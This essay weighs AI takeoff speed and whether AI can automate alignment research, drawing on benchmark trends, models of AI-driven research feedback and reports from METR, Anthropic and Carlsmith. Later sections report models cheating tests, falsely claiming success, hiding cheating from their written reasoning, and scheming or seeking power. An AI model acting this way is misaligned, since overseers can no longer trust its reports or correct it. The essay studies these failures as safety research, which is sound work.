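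Yudkowsky won, but he had thought gold unlikely too. Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 per cent, though he guessed that most academics in AI would agree with him. OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems and missed the sixth, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule, so the event he had put at 4 per cent didn't happen.

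Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, and that he would update less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. He had also explained that the result would be little evidence about continuity, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate. A surprise there was compatible with smooth progress in crowded fields. Progress to gold wasn't especially abrupt either, as AI had reached silver-medal standard in 2024. Christiano misjudged how soon AI would win gold, but the result is better evidence about timelines than about jumps.

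### Three measures of recent progress

When Christiano proposed measuring the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis of such a graph would measure. The essay *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?* raises the same difficulty and adds that a departure from a trend may be a real discontinuity or random noise. Since 2021, researchers have produced several candidate measures.

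The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, and most of the tasks are in software.

| Model | Date | Epoch index | METR time horizon |
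|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

Progress on the Epoch index has been steady but faster since 2024. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra the rate was about 16 points a year. The change in 2024 was an increase in the rate of progress rather than a jump in the score, but it was enough to throw off forecasts based on the earlier trend. A forecast that extended the old slope from April 2024 to September 2026 would have been about 17 points too low, which is the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6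 Astra. The index also tends to hide jumps, because a sudden gain on one test makes little difference to a score based on many.

METR's series has a similar shape. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days from 2024 onwards. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, too little to change the overall pattern. Christiano predicted this kind of regular improvement for coding assistants. The pace is much faster than the yearly doubling he had in mind for AI's impact, but task length and impact are different things.

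A time horizon that doubles regularly looks smooth on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same space. But the horizon grew by about three and a half hours in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by more than eight hours in the next six months. Someone who needs an AI to finish eight-hour tasks at least half the time would have found every model up to GPT-5 inadequate, and Claude Opus 4.6 good enough.

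The series stops being informative at long time horizons, where a jump would matter most. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in March 2026. If a later model jumped to a horizon of several months, these tasks could not distinguish it from one that had kept improving at the previous rate.

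Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, give the opposite impression. The test puts an AI into unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best score was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September under its standard test conditions. The best like-for-like score therefore rose by about 62 percentage points in less than six months. At its recent rate, the Epoch index would have risen by about 7 points in that time.

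Even this jump looks smooth on a suitable scale. If p is the score as a fraction, the odds of success are p/(1 − p). These odds were about 0.005 in March, 0.43 in July and 1.68 in September, so they roughly tripled every month. Steady tripling takes a score from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent in the first month, when hardly anybody would notice, and from about 29 to 55 per cent in the fifth. Three scores are very few, though, and choosing a scale after seeing the data is exactly what Yudkowsky objected to over AlphaGo. It is easy to find a smooth curve afterwards, but nobody could have used this calculation in March to predict when the score would take off.

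The software around a model can also produce a jump. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one setup and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent in another that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. This resembles Yudkowsky's example of a system that works only once its builders add the right component, although the system here already worked fairly well without it.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the same spring that it reached a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. It was nearly useless at the ARC problems, but on tasks like METR's it could complete more than a day's skilled work half the time. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had yet seen anything intermediate in generality between the shallow systems of the time and humans. Models like this one seem to be intermediate in that way, which favours Christiano and gives the first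 premise some support.

Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that the smooth curves don't predict specific abilities. In a comment quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, the essayist Gwern Branwen pointed out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, continued an existing trend in how well models predict text, but that nobody could tell from its score on that measure which new abilities it would have. Yudkowsky added that one could forecast such abilities only after watching AI develop on a few other planets. Christiano replied that he was happy to forecast jobs, revenue or any benchmark instead, and that Yudkowsky should name something better if he disliked those.

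Christiano's offer is fair, but nobody has yet tied the ability levels U and D to a score. If the Epoch index keeps rising by 15 points a year, it will pass 180 in the summer of 2027. But we can't tell from the index whether an AI at 180 could run an alignment project or break out of its developer's control. ARC-AGI-3 suggests that such an ability could go from nearly absent to common within months while the general measures stayed on trend.

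## How AI that does AI research changes the speed

Smooth progress can still speed up. The most likely cause is that AI companies are giving AI more and more of the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965. He wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the idea stayed theoretical for over half a century, until AI became good enough at programming, mathematics and long research tasks to make it plausible.

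A company trains a model and has many copies of it do AI research by writing code, preparing training data and running experiments. Some of this work yields a better training method or a way to get more out of the same chips. The company uses these improvements to train the next model, which is better at research, so the next round goes faster. If this loop makes progress accelerate without any extra chips, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

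Conitzer tried a small version of this loop by asking an AI, in a single instruction, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so without further help, and when he asked it to improve the new model, it tried various changes with some success. But the new model was far weaker than the AI that built it, which didn't surprise him given how little computing power he had as an ordinary user. For the loop to continue, the new model has to be good enough to take over the research.

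People can still be part of the loop. At an event in October 2026, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start such a process. The members found they had different processes in mind. In one, people still do some of the steps, while in another, AI does everything except supply its own hardware. Conitzer thinks the first kind already exists. Whether or not people take part, the length of the window between U and D depends on how much the loop speeds up progress.

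### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 MIRI report, Yudkowsky developed his earlier comparison with reinvested interest. He argued that the speed of self-improvement depends on how much extra intelligence an AI gains from the intelligence it puts into improving itself. The process accelerates if each gain leads to a larger one, and dies away if each leads to a smaller one. His main evidence was human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew for millions of years, and he saw no sign that the returns were falling sharply. He expected an AI's returns to be higher still, because an AI could reinvest its gains.

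This evidence is indirect because it comes from evolution, where smarter brains were not used to design still smarter ones. Researchers could still find it hard to improve on brains that evolution enlarged easily.

Christiano replied in "Takeoff Speeds" that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it. He expected early systems to speed up research slightly and later ones to speed it up a good deal before any system transformed it. He agreed that this would end in runaway growth, but didn't think it would start suddenly. He considered the objection that self-improvement must either die out or explode to be another form of the argument from chimpanzees and humans, and he answered it the same way.

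The mediocre stage has arrived, as Christiano expected. AI agents write most of the code at Anthropic, while people still choose the direction of the research. But the stage could be short, and Christiano now seems to think so. The blogger thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano predicted in November 2026 that very rapid progress would come very soon, and that he called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

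### A model with one parameter

In a simple model, the argument about returns depends on a parameter r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. "Software" here means how much AI capability a company gets from a fixed amount of computing power, and cumulative research input is the total effort ever spent on improving it. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes software four times as good. If r is 0.5, total effort must quadruple for software to double.

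As long as people do the research, r affects the pace of progress but doesn't make it accelerate. If total effort doubles every two years, software doubles r times in that period. When AI does the research, each doubling of software also doubles the amount of research the company gets done in a month, which creates a feedback loop. But ideas also become harder to find, so each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Since the company supplies that effort twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the previous one.

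The table shows this for ten doublings, which together make software about a thousand times better. The first doubling takes six months in every row.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7 years | 27 years |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Such a slowdown is one way the process could, in Conitzer's words, "fizzle out" and leave somewhat better AI of much the same kind.

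When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would finish in a finite time, about 20.5 months at r = 2. Software can't improve without limit, so r must eventually fall, and the model applies only until then.

It would be hard to tell early on which row of the table applies. The first three doublings take about 16 months if r is 1.2 and 18 months if r is 1, and a company could easily attribute that difference to luck or a good hire. The tenth doubling would take two months if r is 1.2 and six months if r is 1.

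### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing past improvements in software with the growth in research effort over the same period. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought in 2025, relied mainly on an Epoch AI study of computer vision, which gives an r of about 1.4. An estimate for the chess program Stockfish is about 0.8. In another Forethought paper later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

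We can't conclude much from a range this wide. In the model above, ten doublings take about 15 months at r = 3.6 and about 9,000 years at r = 0.4. The central value is not far above the boundary at 1.

Another problem with the historical data is that computing power for experiments grew along with the number of AI researchers, and better statistics may not be able to separate their effects. If the extra computing power caused some of the improvement in software, the figures overstate what researchers achieve by themselves, and r is too high. On the other hand, most of these studies measure how efficiently a program reaches a fixed level of performance. They miss improvements that let software do something new, which makes r too low.

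### Whether computing power limits the loop

The model assumes that research speed depends only on the researchers, but they also need chips to test their ideas. A thousand times as many researchers would have to share the chips the company already owns. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown to support the importance of chips. If the world's most brilliant people all worked at one AI company, but with a hundredth of the computing power, progress would probably be slower than it is today.

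Economists often describe this kind of dependence with a formula in which two inputs can partly replace each other:

speed = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour and C is the computing power available for experiments. Both equal 1 today. The weights of one half are only illustrative. The more negative ρ is, the harder it is to replace computing power with labour. If AI multiplies L while C stays at 1, the results are as follows.

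| Research labour | Research speed if ρ = −1 | Research speed if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 times | 1.8 times | 3.0 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 10 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 32 times |

If ρ is −1, no amount of AI labour can more than double the speed of research, and a software intelligence explosion is impossible whatever the value of r. If ρ is −0.2, progress can become extremely fast before the lack of chips stops it from accelerating further.

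Davidson argued in 2025 that ρ is probably close to zero for AI research, and that estimates from other industries are a poor guide. A factory worker can do very little without a machine, but a researcher without enough chips can run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully, stop the failures early, or rewrite the code so that each experiment needs less computing power. AI researchers could do a lot of this. Sceptics answer that results from small experiments often don't carry over to large models. Some methods only show their value at full scale, and a full-scale test takes the same number of chips however skilled the researcher is.

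Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to settle the question with data on staff and computing power at leading AI companies, and got two opposite answers. When they counted raw computing power, labour seemed able to replace it fairly easily. When they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, labour could hardly replace it. The largest models have grown so quickly that companies can run fewer experiments of that size than the growth in their computing power suggests. The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which is difficult for outsiders to find out.

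People can also slow the loop. If they still do a share h of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest instantly, research becomes 1/h times as fast. Research is then twice as fast when half the work is automated, ten times as fast at 90 per cent, and twenty times as fast at 95 per cent. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that each step towards full automation brings a larger gain than the last, so a company loses more and more by keeping people involved.

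Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. This suggests that people are already the slower part of the process. It doesn't mean that research could go five times faster without them, since one person can run many sessions at once and leave most of them idle.

### How long a takeoff might last

Estimates of how long takeoff will last are hard to compare because they use different start and end points. In his 2023 model, now mostly of historical interest, Davidson estimated that AI that can do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective computing power as AI that can do 20 per cent of them. Effective computing power includes gains from better algorithms as well as more chips. He expected it to grow more than fivefold each year during takeoff, and perhaps a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase would take almost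 six years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one.

In his simulations, AI doing AI research shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. His best guess was that takeoff would last three years, with a 25 per cent chance of less than one year and a 20 per cent chance of ten years or more. He expected takeoff to last longer when he counted only tasks in AI research, with about a 30 per cent chance of less than three years. Takeoff measured this way starts earlier, when progress is still slower, because AI would automate a fifth of AI research before it could automate a fifth of the economy.

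Davidson and Houlden started from a later point, when AI can fully automate AI research. They guessed that there was about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress at the recent pace would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses milestones based on what AI can replace. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports the group's estimate that getting from the first milestone to the second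 would take 1.5 years at full speed.

| Estimate | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy | AI could do all of them | 50% chance of under 3 years |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of tasks in AI research | AI could do all of them | 30% chance of under 3 years |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI matches human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks | AI far surpasses people at them | Probably under 1 year |
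| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI fully automates AI research | Over 3 years of progress at the recent pace | 60% chance of under 1 year |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Automated Coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 1.5 years at full speed |

About half of the progress in a takeoff of 1.5 years could come in the last three months. Gan models this period with a capability index that runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. In his scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and an AI at the end of the period does research ten times as fast as one at the start with the same chips. In his example, quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. With these numbers, the index takes about 15 months to reach 0.5, another two to reach 0.75, and one more to reach 1. If D lies near the top of the index, a company that reaches 0.5 has about three months left, although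 it may feel that it has plenty of time.

Twenty-two researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote about the same possibility in a September 2026 working paper for GovAI, an AI policy research centre. Pistillo and colleagues quote the paper's definition of an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that squeezes years' worth of advances "into months or less". Fitting three years of advances into six months would require progress to be six times as fast as before. Davidson also co-wrote the GovAI paper, so it and his two sets of estimates are not independent evidence that takeoff will be short.

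Some researchers expect a longer takeoff because they think software cannot improve much without new hardware. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or builds more chips and the factories that make them. A software improvement can be in use within weeks, but a new chip design has to be manufactured first, and a new factory takes years to build. If a shortage of chips soon limits software progress, rapid progress has to wait until AI and robots can speed up the rest of the supply chain too.

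Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that most of the value of AI will come from automating work across the economy, not from automating research. A takeoff driven by industry would be easier to see coming because it would need mines, power stations and factories, which show up in economic output. It would probably also leave more time to use AI for alignment research. Whether takeoff happens this way depends largely on the value of ρ, which is unresolved.

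### What AI companies have measured

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI does, using a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's AI research at this level rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Over 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, where AI does large parts of the work under close direction. None of the research that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

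OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human effort, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

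These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. If 26 per cent of the work took people no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the remaining 74 per cent. It could also be smaller, because supervision takes time and agents may do work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in September, despite the rapid rise in automation.

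The amount of code gives another indirect estimate. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents must therefore have at least doubled a researcher's total output there. This could follow if output is the product of coding and other work, each raised to the power of its share of a researcher's time. If coding takes a third of the time, eight times as much code doubles total output, because 8^(1/3) is 2.

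Kwa assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025 and that code hasn't become more verbose. That may be too generous, because AI can produce a lot of code that people wouldn't have bothered to write. Others at METR, which published his note, disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output would speed up research by only 30 to 40 per cent, according to the formula that includes both labour and chips.

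Asking researchers how much AI helps them has not worked well either. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the risk, because of its wording and small sample, and because people find this kind of effect hard to judge. METR also complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

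### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Later in 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for about 11 weeks. METR's assessment, published on 5 November and quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, measures progress rather than the amount of work. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

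METR thinks AI probably caused most of the current acceleration, mainly by assisting people and only slightly by doing research alone. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other causes contributed a lot in late 2025. AI capabilities have accelerated before for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which a company can develop without help from AI. A new technique can raise scores as much as a feedback loop would, at least for a while.

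The result also depends on models that the public has not seen. According to thezvi, these unreleased Anthropic models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He says someone who looks only at released models can still argue for that view. METR used the unreleased models in its calculation, but Anthropic removed from the public version of the report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

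Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the exact causes of the acceleration could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. METR said that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

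The staff gave a much higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. They may be exaggerating, as people in such surveys often seem to. But even a real twelvefold gain would be compatible with METR's estimate. In the formula with labour and chips, that gain speeds up research 1.8 times if ρ is −1 and 3 times if ρ is −0.2. METR considers both plausible, so we can't infer from the survey how severe the shortage of chips is.

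METR looked for bottlenecks more directly and found no significant ones in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the view that the software loop already needs new factories to continue. However, METR changed its assessment several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in the present one. Building a chip factory also takes much longer than a year, so the finding is only weak evidence about the later stages of a takeoff.

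Many forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. According to thezvi, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, which it converts into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. This estimate puts Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, and led the group to bring its forecasts forward.

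The acceleration may not continue by itself. A feedback loop is self-sustaining if progress would keep accelerating after the company stopped adding chips and people. Anthropic has kept adding computing power, and its progress could be twice as fast even if r were below 1. METR lists a July 2026 note by Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a paper that models whether the feedback could become self-sustaining. In September, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the loops were not there yet. METR's later figures show a faster pace than most people expected at the time, but they don't contradict that judgement.

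The loop doesn't have to sustain itself to shorten the window, however, since any speed-up between U and D does so.

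## How capable AI must be to help with alignment

The length of the window also depends on when it opens, and people disagree about how much help from AI should count as reaching U. At the lowest standard, U1, AI assists human researchers by writing code, summarising papers or pointing out a flaw in an idea. At U2, AI multiplies their output several times over, say by ten. At U3, it does the whole research job, from choosing a question to judging what the answer means, as well as the top human experts.

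Getting from U1 to U2 takes more than a faster assistant, because somebody has to check the assistant's work. If a researcher needs one day to check a project that would have taken her ten days to do, AI can multiply her output by at most ten, however fast it works.

### Christiano, Leike and Carlsmith on useful AI

Christiano expects AI to make small contributions by suggesting ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing changes, well before it can double the pace of AI research. On this view, AI's contribution starts at U1 and grows from there. Early help is valuable if researchers can learn from small experiments, which Christiano thinks they can. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he accepts Yudkowsky's claim that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before that try.

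Jan Leike proposed the "alignment MVP" in 2022, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. The name comes from "minimum viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. An alignment MVP is an AI that is aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many things in parallel. It also would not have to be fully aligned, as long as it sometimes gave researchers useful information. AI companies could then turn money and chips into alignment research, which is roughly U2.

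Leike's case relies on the idea that judging a proposal is often easier than coming up with one. If so, people could ask an AI for a million proposals and keep the best, but the reviewers would have to be very accurate. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is good, and reviewers accept every good one and 1% of the bad ones. They would accept 1,000 good proposals and about 10,000 bad ones out of the million. More accurate reviewing would improve that ratio, but asking for more proposals wouldn't.

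In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" but sets a higher standard. His version must safely perform every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts (U3). He considers this a more realistic target than an aligned superintelligence, arguing that anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence unaided could also build an alignment MVP, while the reverse may not hold. People might still supervise such a system and review its work. Carlsmith reserves the term "hand-off" for when they no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe and good.

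Leike and Carlsmith use the same name for different systems, so someone defending the plan can easily cite Leike's modest system when asked whether people can build it, and Carlsmith's expert when asked whether it would be enough. The difference between the two systems matters even more if a U3 system would already be dangerous.

### What each kind of alignment work demands

Carlsmith divides alignment research according to how people evaluate it.

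| Kind of work | Example | How people judge a result | What AI has to do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a score | Making a model flatter its users less | The score goes up or down | Write code, try many methods, learn from each score |
| Experimental science | Finding out why a model misbehaves after a certain kind of training | Further experiments support or contradict the explanation | Design fair tests, interpret the results, drop ideas that fail |
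| Conceptual work | Deciding whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe | People think and argue about it | Reason well when no experiment can expose its mistakes |

A score alone does not always show whether alignment training has worked. Carlsmith cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. Anyone who had only counted the bad intentions it expressed would have reported a success. It took further investigation to find that the training had hidden the model's cheating without removing it.

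Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating such experimental work. Researchers can rerun an AI model as often as they like and look at its internal workings, and they don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. The experiments also often need less computing power than those in capabilities research, though they could need more if dangerous tendencies arise during a model's initial training, which is expensive to repeat.

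Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual work, which he defines by how people evaluate it rather than by the skill needed to produce it. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, even though it was a major conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. In philosophy and futurism, people mostly have to rely on thinking about the question, and disagreements last much longer. Carlsmith knows people who consider conceptual work the only alignment research that matters, and others who consider it irrelevant. He assumes people will need a good deal more of it before they can build a safe superintelligence.

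These kinds of work are hard to separate in practice. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that searches another model for bad behaviour. The AI has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to build the test and how to read the results, even though the task looks well defined. Somebody then has to combine all the findings into a judgement about whether the next model is safe.

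Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think that even correct findings can add up to a wrong conclusion. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of scheming, and that each paper's test would miss a scheming model half the time but never flag a model that isn't scheming. Ten reassuring results would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1 per cent if the papers' errors were independent, but only to 33 per cent if all ten papers depended on the same assumption and so were right or wrong together.

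Automation could make this worse, because copies of one AI share the same training and so share many of the same blind spots. Training also rewards an AI for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues cite current models as a warning. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of its attempts. People can still catch many errors like these fairly easily, but errors in research that nobody knows how to check would be harder to catch.

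### Starting with the work people can check

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first, then using it to test how far people can trust AI with conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields, who couldn't judge such work unaided, would then try to reproduce the results with the AI's help. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps readers find them. A third option is to train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, as evidence of how it would do on problems too hard for people to check. An AI that was good at experimental research could devise and run many of these tests.

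The last step, from work people can evaluate to work they can't, is the difficult one. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if nobody can evaluate an AI's performance on a task, nobody can directly measure how well its skills carry over to that task. In most sciences, later results expose earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and then Einstein's work led them to abandon the idea. But a mistake about alignment might be discovered only after a company had deployed a misaligned AI. Carlsmith concedes that his tests are hardest to run in the fields that most resemble conceptual alignment research, because experts there often disagree on the answers. But he thinks philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work, which would give researchers a standard to test against.

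One reader of Carlsmith's essay suspected that the hard part of the problem was unintentionally being moved back and forth between the time before the alignment MVP and the time after. The MVP is supposed to do the difficult thinking, but people may need to do much of it themselves to build an MVP they can trust. The reader also saw a tension in keeping humans involved. If the research can't proceed without them, a company can't quickly turn vast computing power into alignment research. If it can, the AI has to make sure that all the pieces add up to a workable plan, which is among the hardest conceptual tasks.

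Carlsmith replied that people could watch the research as it appeared and step in only when they saw a problem. He also accepted treating the alignment MVP as an AI that is ready for hand-off and able to make long-term plans, because he didn't think this changed much in his argument. He is cautiously optimistic that building one requires no major conceptual advance that people can't test, just as creating an AI that does physics doesn't require doing a lot of physics. The comparison is limited because people can check the AI's physics by experiment, but they would have to trust a conceptual alignment researcher partly based on its performance on other tasks.

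### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a direct test of AI on alignment work with a measurable score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten alignment failures and had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small AI models to misbehave less. The agents worked on one failure at a time.

First, four AI "librarians" surveyed the research. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped making progress. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, picked a method, and described it in a short paper before testing it. A monitoring AI inspected the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The rules barred agents from using test questions or copying a stronger model's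 answers, and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The score, "safety headroom closed", is the share of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score that the training closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half of its gap to 1. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n results together and takes the nth root. This penalises uneven progress. Results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and if there is no improvement on even one test, the combined score is zero.

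| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user actually wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
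| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's belief instead of holding to the truth | 26% |

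For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The retrained models also did better than the originals in almost every case when another AI tried to provoke misbehaviour in open-ended conversations. These models were still small, with at most about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In separate week-long runs, agents also reduced all ten failures at the same time in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters.

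Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed about 10 per cent of the headroom, compared with 67 per cent for the agents. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

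The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People submitted about four ideas for each failure and couldn't revise them after seeing the results. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and kept the best, and the highest of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. Researchers who could revise their ideas might have done much better. Still, agents could easily repeat experiments in practice too.

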